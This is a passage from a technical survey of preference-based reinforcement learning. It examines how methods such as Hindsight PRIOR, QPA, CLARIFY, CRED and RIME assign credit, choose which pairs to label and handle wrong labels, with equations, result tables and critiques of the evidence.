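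The cross-entropy loss also gives the predicted reward at every step a gradient of the same size. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.73, the gradient on each predicted reward in the preferred segment has size 0.27, whether the arm is grasping the handle or waiting. The predicted rewards come to differ between steps only because one network has to fit many segments. Waiting occurs in both preferred and rejected segments, so its gradients roughly cancel, while grasping occurs mostly in preferred segments, so its predicted reward rises. With few labels, there are too few segments for this to work well.

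Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the rewards that a standard model learned from recorded Meta-World behaviour. In the box-closing task, the rewards barely varied within each segment. In the peg-unplugging task, more than 40% of steps had a benchmark reward below 0.05, but the model's predictions clustered around 0.4 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher return. This overstates the effect, because the gradient is still 0.27 when the returns differ by 1. A simpler explanation is that the loss pushes the rewards of all steps in a segment equally.

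### How the method shares out the return

Hindsight PRIOR keeps PEBBLE's training loop and adds a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. It then works in four steps:

1. A transformer learns to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. It trains on behaviour the agent has already stored, so it needs no labels and no extra interaction with the environment.

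2. The method runs each labelled segment through the transformer and reads its attention weights. An attention layer combines information from different steps as a weighted average, and the weights add up to one. The method takes the weights behind the final prediction, adds each state's weight to that of its action, and averages over the layers. The result, $\alpha_t$, is the estimated importance of step $t$.

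3. The reward model predicts a reward for every step. The method adds these up to get the predicted return, $\hat R$, and shares it out in proportion to importance, so the target for step $t$ is $\alpha_t \hat R$.

4. An extra loss pulls the predicted rewards towards these targets:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat R\right)^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}$$

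Here $T$ is the number of steps, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ brings the two losses to a similar scale. The value of $\lambda$ is 1,000 for the arm tasks and 5 for walking and running.

Suppose the reward model predicts 2 for each of three steps, a return of 6, and the attention weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1:

| Step | Current reward | Attention weight | Target | Change needed |
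|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.2 | +2.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

The extra loss starts at 2.48. The three changes add up to zero, so reaching the targets would leave the return at 6 and the predicted preference unchanged. In effect, the extra loss selects among reward functions that fit the label equally well.

This technique, return redistribution, comes from work on tasks whose reward arrives late, often only at the end. The return is known in those tasks, but Hindsight PRIOR redistributes a return predicted by the reward model, so errors in that prediction carry over to the targets.

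The targets all have the same sign as the return. If an arm lifts a cup, worth 5, and then drops it, worth −4, the return is 1, so the drop can't get a negative target whatever the attention weights are. The targets also depend on where zero is on the reward scale. Subtracting one segment's average reward from every reward leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, but it makes that segment's return and targets zero, so its attention weights no longer have any effect.

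Verma and Metcalf use SURF's reward network, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If a 50-step segment has a predicted return of 30, any step with more than 1/30 of the weight has a target reward above 1, which the network cannot output. The method can therefore raise the rewards of important steps, but it cannot concentrate the return on one or two of them.

### Results with an oracle's labels

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six Meta-World arm tasks and three walking or running tasks from DeepMind Control, a suite of simulated bodies. An oracle supplied the labels, and each result is an average of five runs. They compared the method with PEBBLE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, and with RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree.

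| Method | Meta-World | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| SURF | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| PEBBLE | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RUNE | 0.53 | 0.49 |

A score of 1 would match soft actor-critic trained on the benchmark reward. The scores average performance over all of training, so a method that learns faster scores higher even if all methods end at the same level. On Door Open, for example, Hindsight PRIOR reached a 100% success rate after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for the other methods. Because labels arrived at fixed intervals, it had also used fewer labels to reach that rate.

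Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on all six arm tasks, by margins of 0.02 to 0.10 over the next best method. Among the walking and running tasks, it led on Cheetah, but SURF did better on Walker (0.66 against 0.60) and PEBBLE was ahead by 0.01 on Quadruped. SURF and Meta-Reward-Net were no better than PEBBLE on the arm tasks, unlike in their original studies.

Verma and Metcalf also flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random, like B-Pref's Mistake labeller. Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE at every error rate, and even with 20% of its labels wrong, it beat PEBBLE trained on correct labels. One possible reason is that the world model is trained without the labels, so a flipped label cannot distort the attention weights, though it can still distort the return that those weights are used to divide.

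The experiment covered one task, Window Open, where Hindsight PRIOR already had one of its largest leads over PEBBLE with correct labels. It did not include SURF or Meta-Reward-Net. The result is encouraging for random errors, but Verma and Metcalf did not test errors concentrated on one kind of behaviour.

### What the ablations isolate

The most useful ablation replaces the attention weights with equal ones, so that each step's target is the segment's average reward. This performed about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better, and clearly worse than Hindsight PRIOR. The gains therefore depend on how the return is redistributed. But equal weights flatten the rewards, which is the fault the method is meant to correct. Random or shuffled weights would have been a better control, because they would also produce uneven rewards but without any information about the segment.

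Another variant was meant to amplify the attention weights. It rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and then applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to one. This limits the largest weight to about 2.7 times the smallest. In the example, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 become 0.24, 0.55 and 0.20, so the differences shrink. They grow only if the original weights were nearly equal. The variant performed about as well as the original, so the exact sizes of the weights seem to matter little.

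To test whether any knowledge of the environment's dynamics would help, Verma and Metcalf dropped the redistribution and trained the reward network to represent how states lead to one another. This improved only marginally on PEBBLE and did not match Hindsight PRIOR.

In another experiment, $\lambda$ was so large that the preference labels had almost no influence, and the agent learned nothing. This was bound to happen because predicting zero reward everywhere makes every target zero too, which minimizes the extra loss. The labels are needed to determine whether a moment was good or bad, since attention weights can only indicate that it matters.

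Hindsight PRIOR's performance held up when segments were four times longer, at 200 steps. Adding SURF's pseudo-labels and cropping gave no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone.

### Prediction weights and human attention

The method assumes that the moments most useful for predicting what comes next are also the ones a person noticed when judging the clip. Verma and Metcalf cite psychological research showing that people attend only to what they need for a judgement. This research supports weighting moments unequally, but it does not show that a next-state predictor gives the right weights.

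The steps the transformer weights most heavily may not be the ones that decided a person's label. In the simulated robot tasks, the latest state and action contain nearly everything needed to predict the next state, so a perfect predictor could put all its weight on the final step. The transformer did spread its weight over earlier steps, but its training objective does little to favor the ones a viewer would choose. If a robot arm knocks over a glass at the edge of the table, a person will probably judge the whole clip by that moment, even though it may hardly help predict where the arm goes next.

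As evidence for the idea, Verma and Metcalf examined attention weights on the game Montezuma's Revenge and on some Meta-World tasks. They found considerable overlap between highly weighted moments and moments that mattered for the task. In one Montezuma clip, for example, the character jumps from a platform to a rope, and the transformer put high weight on the point of launch. Verma and Metcalf judged the overlap themselves on selected clips, and they report no count of how often the two failed to match. They also concede that different people may find different moments important, and leave the comparison with human attention to future work.

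The main experiments cannot show whether Hindsight PRIOR's weights match a labeller's attention, because the oracle that supplies the labels weighs every step equally. With such an oracle, the best possible division of the return among steps would reproduce the benchmark reward. Hindsight PRIOR's gains suggest that its weights bring the learned reward closer to the benchmark reward, perhaps because benchmark rewards also peak at events such as contact with an object. Verma and Metcalf go further and call a state's importance for prediction a strong proxy for its contribution to a preference decision. Their results support that claim for an oracle's decisions on these tasks, but not for a person's.

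### The 2022 version with symbolic descriptions

An earlier version of the method used attention for a different reason. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, defined important states as those the agent visits often, and used a transformer's attention weights as a substitute for counting visits. The 2024 method uses similar weights to estimate what a viewer noticed. The states an agent visits often can easily differ from the ones a viewer notices, for example when an arm spends most of a clip approaching a handle and the viewer judges only the grasp.

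The 2022 version also derived weights from a separate network that predicted the label from both clips, by measuring how strongly each state affected the prediction. This was meant to handle cases where a clip wins only because the other clip went wrong, so nothing in the winning clip deserves special credit. Hindsight PRIOR dropped this part, so a clip gets the same weights whatever it was compared with. People probably do not judge this way, since a stumble may decide one comparison but not matter in another where both robots stumble.

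The method could compute both sets of weights from symbolic descriptions of states instead of raw measurements. The test was an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent had to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. Eight true-or-false statements described its position, such as whether it was at the left edge. The method recovered the structure of the reward from 40 queries labeled by a perfect scripted teacher, whereas PEBBLE needed 96. A version without symbols also learned to reach the goal, but its rewards were less accurate. Neither PEBBLE nor the new method succeeded with queries of only three or five steps.

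The symbols made this task easier than it looks, because one of the eight statements was true only in the bottom right corner, which was the goal. Verma and Metcalf suggest that the labeller could supply the vocabulary. That is reasonable if people can list in advance what matters to them, but it moves part of the reward design back to a person.

### Learning the weights from the labels

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, had already proposed unequal weights, but they learn them from the preference labels. Their model changes the preference formula itself by replacing the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

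$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_t w_t^A \hat r_t^A \;-\; \sum_t w_t^B \hat r_t^B\right)}}$$

The first transformer reads the segment in order. Its output at each step depends on that step and everything before it, so the predicted reward can reflect what has already happened. This allowed the team to teach a simulated robot a double backflip, which requires counting rotations. The robot failed to learn it from a model that scored each state and action alone.

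A second attention layer then looks at the whole segment at once. For each step it computes a reward $\hat r_t$ and two lists of numbers, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. Comparing queries with keys gives the weights:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

where $H$ is the segment's length. The weights add up to one, and the ordinary cross-entropy loss trains the rewards and weights together. The policy then trains on the rewards alone, without the weights.

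The two methods therefore use importance differently. In Preference Transformer, a weight of 0.7 means that a label affects that step's reward seven times as strongly as it affects the reward of a step with a weight of 0.1, but the reward can still end up near zero. In Hindsight PRIOR, a step with a weight of 0.7 must receive 70% of the return.

Learning the weights from labels avoids assuming that prediction resembles human attention, but it brings back the original ambiguity because the labels constrain only the products of weights and rewards. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 with rewards of 3 and 1 give a weighted sum of 1.4, as do weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with rewards of 1 and 2. The policy would favour the first moment in the first case and the second moment in the other.

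Kim and colleagues tested the model on recorded behaviour, using preferences they gave themselves as well as a scripted teacher's. On four maze tasks for a legged robot, the average scores were:

| Reward model | Human labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 50 |
| Network with memory, equal weights | 24 | 39 |
| Standard model | 20 | 26 |

Preference Transformer had a clear advantage even with the scripted teacher, which weighed every moment equally. At least that part of the gain cannot come from recovering a labeller's uneven attention, and Kim and colleagues attribute it to the model's use of history. The advantage was larger with human labels, which fits the idea that people weigh moments unequally. But the comparison model with a memory is a different kind of network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

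Kim and colleagues examined the weights by plotting them for one successful and one failed maze segment. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. *PrefMMT* (2024), a successor with separate attention for states and actions, also relies on plots to judge whether its weights are meaningful.

Gao and colleagues got less favourable results for Preference Transformer. On the box-closing task, its rewards varied more within a segment than the standard model's but were far from the benchmark reward. Across eight Meta-World tasks with 200 labels each, agents trained with Preference Transformer succeeded 39% of the time on average, compared with 42% for the standard model. The results may differ from Kim and colleagues' because their maze tasks depend more on history.

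Gao and colleagues' method takes its weights from one expert demonstration, giving more weight to steps that resemble the expert's. They tried these weights in a weighted sum, like Preference Transformer's, and in Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution loss. On three tasks with 200 labels, the weighted sum averaged a 61% success rate and the redistribution loss 36%, compared with 32% for the standard model with no weights. They suspect the redistribution loss conflicts with the preference loss. The results suggest that how a method uses its weights can matter as much as where they come from, though the comparison did not include attention weights from a world model.

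### Checking the weights against people

Interpreting attention weights as human attention assumes that the weights show what the network relied on and that people relied on the same things. The first assumption is easy to test. *CVTA* (2026), which forecasts irregular time series, cites Jain and Wallace's argument that attention weights may not reflect what drives a model's predictions. It then removes the three most heavily weighted variables from its model, and accuracy falls substantially. Verma and Metcalf could run the same test on moments in a clip.

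*AttnSR* (2026) uses attention to assign credit to the steps of language-model agents, but relies less on the raw weights than Hindsight PRIOR does. It reduces the weight of recent steps to correct for a bias towards them. It also combines the layers' weights with a geometric mean, which lowers a step's weight when the layers disagree. If two layers give a step weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Hindsight PRIOR's ordinary average is 0.5, while the geometric mean is 0.3 before rescaling.

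A direct test of the second assumption would record where people look, or which moments they say mattered, as they compare clips of behaviour, and then check the model's weights against those records. No one seems to have run this test yet, though recent gaze studies come close.

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people making 1,800 choices between two images. Gaze was evenly divided until about a second before the decision, then moved towards the image the person chose. Gaze still predicted the choice 68% of the time when the last place a person looked was excluded. People also switched between the images more often when they were unsure. Gaze carries information that the label leaves out, but a study of still images cannot show which moment of a clip decided a preference.

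*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares a network's attention with human gaze directly, by counting how many of the ten image regions with the most attention were also among those people looked at most. The overlap was 19% for an ordinary robot-control model and 51% for one trained to match gaze. The comparison used image regions rather than moments in time, and the model was choosing actions rather than predicting states. Still, the 19% overlap is a reason not to assume that attention learned for another purpose will match a person's.

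The peak-end rule from psychology says that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. *PREFAB* (2026) uses this rule to decide when people should rate their own emotions. If it also holds for clips of robots, this simple rule might predict the weight people give each moment better than a world model does.

Another option is to ask labellers to explain their preferences in their own words, as *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) does. One person wrote that a robot moving through a corridor had stayed further from people and gone more slowly. A language model turned this into two features, large distance and low speed, both judged good. The method then searched the preferred clip for the moments where distance was greatest and speed lowest, and adjusted their rewards through an added loss term. The designers must list the possible features beforehand,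 and the chosen moments may not be the ones the person had in mind. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also collects reasons with each preference, and trains the reward model to predict both the preference and the reasons.

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets the labeller mark the important steps directly. An extra loss trains the reward model to be most sensitive to its inputs at those steps. With 700 comparisons per task, this conclusively sped up learning on Hopper, but the improvement on Walker and Cheetah was within the margin of error. The marks came from a program that analysed an already trained policy, so these tests also don't show which moments a person would have chosen.

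## Choosing which pairs to label: query-policy alignment

SURF, Meta-Reward-Net and Hindsight PRIOR all try to learn more from each label. A method can also reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing better pairs to label. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that most methods choose badly, because many of the pairs show behaviour that the agent has already abandoned. Their alternative, QPA (query-policy alignment), takes its pairs from the agent's latest behaviour.

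### The usual aim: a reward model that is accurate everywhere

Methods for choosing pairs include random (or uniform) sampling, disagreement sampling and uncertainty sampling. For disagreement sampling, PEBBLE and SURF draw a large random batch of pairs and keep those whose predictions vary most across three reward models. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%.

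Uncertainty and disagreement can favour different pairs. If all three models predict 50% for a pair, uncertainty is at its maximum but there is no disagreement. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree, and either answer would be strong evidence against one of them.

These schemes all aim to make the reward model accurate across everything the agent has done. But Ibarz et al. and the PEBBLE team both found that the more elaborate schemes sometimes did little better than choosing pairs at random, and Hu et al. set out to explain why.

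### Labels on behaviour the agent has abandoned

Their explanation is that stored behaviour goes out of date. Once a simulated walker has learned to stand, a label comparing two ways of lying on the floor may improve the reward model on average, but it does little to help with the walker's current problem.

An experiment illustrates this with a point that starts at (1, 1) on a flat map and must reach (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. An oracle compares five-step segments by their distance from the goal. PEBBLE gets eight labels in total, one at a time. The first pair is always random. After that, one version keeps choosing at random, another uses disagreement sampling, and a third takes segments the point has just produced.

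Random and disagreement sampling mostly picked segments from places the current policy rarely visited. The version with fresh segments did much better. Its learned reward differed from the benchmark reward but penalised detours more strictly, which helped because the best route is a straight line.

Hu and colleagues then checked for the same problem on three walking and running tasks. PEBBLE's queries showed behaviour that was unlikely under the current policy. When they switched PEBBLE's queries to recent segments, the behaviour in them became more likely under the policy and performance improved considerably. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the choice of pairs.

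They also give a mathematical argument. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the average error from fitting the Q-function there. The average error in the estimated value of the policy's behaviour is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can shift the estimated value by up to 1. Errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in the formula. But the bound covers only how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it does not yet take, and the bound allows the reward model to be completely wrong about those.

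### How QPA works

QPA makes three changes to PEBBLE, which together take about 20 lines of code:

1. It picks random pairs from the latest 10 episodes on most tasks, and from the latest 30 or 60 on the arm tasks. PEBBLE picks from the latest 100. QPA trains only one reward model, since it has no disagreement to measure.
2. It takes half of each training batch for the policy and Q-function from the recent episodes and half from the whole replay buffer. This gives the Q-function more practice where the reward model has fresh labels. After the last label, QPA goes back to sampling the whole buffer evenly.
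3. It makes 20 shorter pairs from each labelled pair by cropping the segments, as SURF does, to between 35 and 45 steps.

Hu and colleagues tested QPA with an oracle's labels, running each task five times. The arm tasks show success rates and the others show average returns:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
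| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

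QPA's lead over PEBBLE is clearest on Walker, where QPA scored 672 with 60 labels and PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. On the arm tasks, QPA's success rate was only five to seven percentage points higher than PEBBLE's, and success rates mostly varied by about 40 points between runs.

A later retest gives more reason to doubt QPA's advantage over PEBBLE on arm tasks. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on six arm tasks with 250 to 1,000 labels each, and both averaged 53%. They were promoting a rival method, but they had no obvious reason to favour PEBBLE over QPA.

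The ablations suggest that recent pairs and mixed replay work best together, and that cropping usually helps. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole replay buffer. Widening the window of recent episodes to 50 removed the benefit on the Quadruped running task. Narrowing it to five did not always help, and Hu and colleagues suspect that pairs from so few episodes are too similar to be informative.

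Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs for Cheetah, and QPA again beat PEBBLE. The benchmark rewards only forward speed, so an oracle ranks a cheetah that lies down while still moving forward above one that stands still. The researchers did not rank them this way, and the agent trained on their labels ran more naturally than an oracle-trained agent, which sometimes rolled over. They could skip pairs they found hard to judge without counting them towards the 100, so they may have viewed more than 100 pairs.

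### When the questions become too local

A method that queries only current behaviour may never learn that very different behaviour would be better. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows this on another navigation task. Early labels led QPA to a poor region of the map, and it was still there after 20 labels because all its new pairs came from that region.

PB² trains three agents instead of one. The first maximises the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that reveal which agent is acting, but only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. The labeller then compares segments from different agents. With four labels on a navigation task, PB² had an average return of −211, against −406 for QPA. With ten labels, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127.

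These results seem to conflict with the finding that wider sampling hurts QPA. They probably differ because the added segments come from different sources. Hu and colleagues added old segments from a single agent, many from when it was worse at the task, whereas PB² adds new segments from agents that do nearly as well as the best one.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the agent explore behaviour that is close to its current policy but not yet covered by the labels, and mixes familiar and unfamiliar segments in the queries.

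PoLiCER, from Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, replaces recency with a more direct measure. It chooses segments by how likely they are under the current policy. The standard way to compute this is to add up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in a segment:

$$\log \pi(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

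An old segment can score well if the policy would still take the same actions, and a recent one can score badly if new labels have just changed the policy. However, the score depends only on the actions, so it can be high for a segment that begins in a state the agent no longer visits.

Heo and colleagues argue that aligned queries alone give guidance that is too local. The reward model overfits to the early labels, and value estimates become too high. Their method, PoLiCER, therefore selectively resets the reward model and its Q-function based on the Q-function's outputs. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on walking and arm tasks. A reset can undo overfitting to early labels, but it would not correct a wrong label, because the reset model could learn it again from the stored data.

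### A labeller on call throughout training

Someone has to answer aligned queries while the agent trains. For Walker, QPA requested ten labels every 20,000 steps. At the 2017 contractors' pace, each session would take less than a minute, but the labeller would have to return nine times. The humanoid needed 200 sessions of 50 labels each, which would take 8 to 14 hours in total at the same pace.

Late answers would lose much of the benefit, because the policy would have changed by the time they arrived. Training could pause to wait for them, but its speed would then depend on the labeller's schedule. In 2017, contractors' irregular hours made progress uneven on one task.

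QPA also can't help when all the labels have already been collected. If the recordings are fixed but not yet labelled, a method can still choose which ones to have labelled. *OPRIDE* (2026) criticises disagreement sampling in this setting too, as an inefficient way to find the best policy.

### Do these methods ask harder questions?

An oracle labels a near-tie as accurately as an obvious difference, so experiments with oracle labels cannot show whether a method picks pairs that people find hard to compare.

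*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect this of disagreement sampling. It assumes that each reward model's estimate of a segment's return has a random error of the same typical size, and shows that the predicted preferences then vary most when the true returns are close. Suppose three models have errors of −2, 0 and +2 in their estimates of the gap in return between two segments. If the true gap is 0, they predict preferences of 12%, 50% and 88%. If it is 5, the same errors give 95%, 99% and 99.9%. Disagreement sampling would choose the pair with a true gap of 0.

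The assumption of equal errors is strong. Reward models may make much larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, and disagreement sampling could then pick pairs that are easy to tell apart. Two segments with similar returns can also look different. A slow, upright walk and a fast stumble could earn the same reward, but a person might firmly prefer one of them.

The available measurements mostly support the argument. In *S-EPOA*, the researchers labelled 60 pairs at each of several gaps in return, and they agreed with the benchmark less often as the gap shrank. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, found the same, and also that people skipped more of the close pairs. They then counted how many of each method's queries a scripted teacher could answer if it skipped pairs with similar returns:

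| Task | Disagreement sampling | Standard reward model, no disagreement sampling | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 32% | 47% | 76% |
| Hammer | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| Sweep Into | 26% | 37% | 69% |
| Walker | 16% | 36% | 47% |

This teacher was hard to please. It skipped a pair unless the returns differed by at least half the average return of a segment.

Although disagreement sampling got fewer answers, it produced better policies than the standard reward model on all nine tasks in the study, so the answers it did get may have been more useful. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper reports two different success rates for the standard model on Dial Turn, 14% and 57%, with the same teacher and number of queries.

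The evidence that QPA's questions are harder is less direct. QPA's designers suspected that very recent segments were too similar, and PB² includes a simulated test in which the scripted teacher answered at random whenever two returns differed by less than 10% of the larger one. With this teacher, QPA's return on Walker was about 400, against 750 for PB², although the two were about equal when the teacher made no errors.

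This treats pairs with similar returns as difficult, so it does not show how often people would misjudge QPA's pairs. In the small Cheetah test, QPA still outperformed PEBBLE with human labels, but the labellers knew the task well and could skip pairs. None of these studies compared people's error rates on QPA's pairs and on random pairs.

### Avoiding pairs that people cannot judge

*S-EPOA* looks for pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart. Before any labelling, one policy learns a range of distinct behaviours, or skills. The method then scores each pair by multiplying a measure of how much the skills differ in predicted return by a measure of how much the reward models disagree. *SENIOR* uses a simpler rule for robot arms, choosing segments in which the gripper moves a lot and in different directions. Ni and colleagues describe such pairs as easy for people to label, but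 a scripted teacher gave all their labels.

CLARIFY is an offline method that learns from the labeller which pairs are ambiguous. A network maps each segment to a vector. Training pushes the vectors of two segments apart if the labeller could choose between them and pulls them together if the labeller answered "can't tell".

A second loss uses the direction of the preferences. Take two labelled pairs, with winners at $z^+$ and $z'^+$ and losers at $z^-$ and $z'^-$, and let $d$ be the distance between two points:

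$$L_{\text{quad}} = -\left[d(z^+, z'^-) + d(z'^+, z^-) - d(z^+, z'^+) - d(z^-, z'^-)\right]$$

Minimising this moves winners closer together, losers closer together, and the two groups apart. It also lets the method learn from combinations of labels, so 100 clear labels give 4,950 pairs of pairs.

CLARIFY then estimates which distances usually led to a clear answer. It rejects many of the candidate pairs at other distances and applies disagreement sampling to the rest. Choosing only pairs at the distances most likely to give a clear answer lowered success from 78% to 61% on Dial Turn and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into. The researchers think those queries were too similar.

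In a test with human labels on Walker, they compared CLARIFY with disagreement sampling, running each three times with 100 labels per run:

| Result | CLARIFY | Disagreement sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the labellers could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the benchmark | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

For every 100 pairs shown, CLARIFY got about 55 answers that matched the benchmark and 8 that did not, compared with 36 and 18 for disagreement sampling. That is a large difference given that only the choice of pairs changed. But the labellers were the researchers, and their instructions listed the benchmark's criteria in order of priority. People outside the team might disagree with the benchmark for reasons that clearer pairs would not remove.

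### Designing the question and the scene: CRED

All these methods choose among segments that an agent has already produced. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, create new ones for the purpose of asking about them. Their reward is a weighted sum of a few features chosen by the designers, such as path length and the distance travelled on grass. The method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after every answer. To make a query, it does the following:

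1. It samples many sets of weights from the distribution and keeps a few that differ widely.
2. It plans the best route for each set, as if those weights were the person's true preferences.
3. It picks the two routes whose comparison should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most.
4. It repeats this in other versions of the scene, with objects moved or road surfaces changed, and shows the person the most informative pair it has found.

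The third step favours questions with a clear answer. Suppose only two equally likely sets of weights remain. If both predict a 50% chance of choosing route A, the answer gives no information about which set is right. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the answer gives about 0.7 bits of information out of a possible 1. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two questions equally, because the average prediction is 50% in both.

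Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people recruited on a university campus. Each saw pairs of routes drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene, and answered six queries per task with each of three methods. One of the other methods planned routes with the average of the current weights and some random variation. The other used random routes in random scenes. The figures below are medians, and accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one:

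| Measure | CRED | Average weights | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop task | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant, except for its lead in accuracy over random routes on the tabletop task. Testing with a simulated labeller can miss problems that human labellers have. Random routes had been competitive with CRED in simulated delivery tasks, but they did not have to reach the destination, and people found them harder to interpret.

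The researchers told participants to keep the robot arm away from electronics in one task and the delivery robot off asphalt in the other, so that there would be a correct reward to compare with. The researchers also chose the exact weights, including a penalty for long routes. The study therefore measures how well people can convey a stated objective through comparisons, rather than how well they can convey their own preferences. Someone with mixed feelings about speed and safety might find the same questions harder.

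CRED also needs a simulator whose scenes it can change and features that designers can list in advance. For a task like the humanoid's, the designers would first have to describe good standing as a short list of features. CRED plans several routes in many scenes for every question, which takes a lot of computing but may be worthwhile when six answers are enough.

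## Learning from wrong labels: RIME and tests with structured errors

Clearer questions reduce wrong labels but do not eliminate them. Even with CLARIFY, labellers who knew the benchmark's criteria disagreed with it on 13% of the pairs they judged. Another approach is to assume that some labels are wrong and try to find them. *RIME* (2024), by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, does this by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. RIME builds on PEBBLE and is the main baseline in several later studies of wrong labels.

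### How RIME sorts labels

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual exceptions. Random labelling errors form no pattern, so a partly trained reward model should give most of them a low probability. Whenever RIME updates the reward model, it computes each label's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. It keeps labels whose loss is below a lower threshold, flips those whose loss is above an upper threshold, and leaves the rest out of that update.

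The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\, s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training.

The first two terms come from a lower bound on the loss of a wrong label. Suppose no correct label has a loss above $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which is close to $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ when $\rho$ is small. The third term adds tolerance because the agent keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, on which even correct labels can have a high loss.

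If the largest trusted loss is 0.3 and the spread term is 0.1, the threshold is 1.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.45. RIME then drops labels to which the model gives a probability below about 0.23. The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10$, or 6.9, so RIME flips labels with a probability below 0.001. The table shows what happens to a label that contradicts the model's prediction:

| Predicted gap in return | Probability of the label | Loss | What RIME does |
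|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Keeps it |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | Keeps it |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | Drops it |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | Flips it |

RIME's weakness is that it measures $\rho$ on the labels it selected, some of which may be wrong. Flipping labels has the same weakness as SURF's pseudo-labels, since the reward model's prediction replaces the labeller's answer. If the model is confidently wrong about some behaviour, RIME will reverse the correct labels that could have fixed the error.

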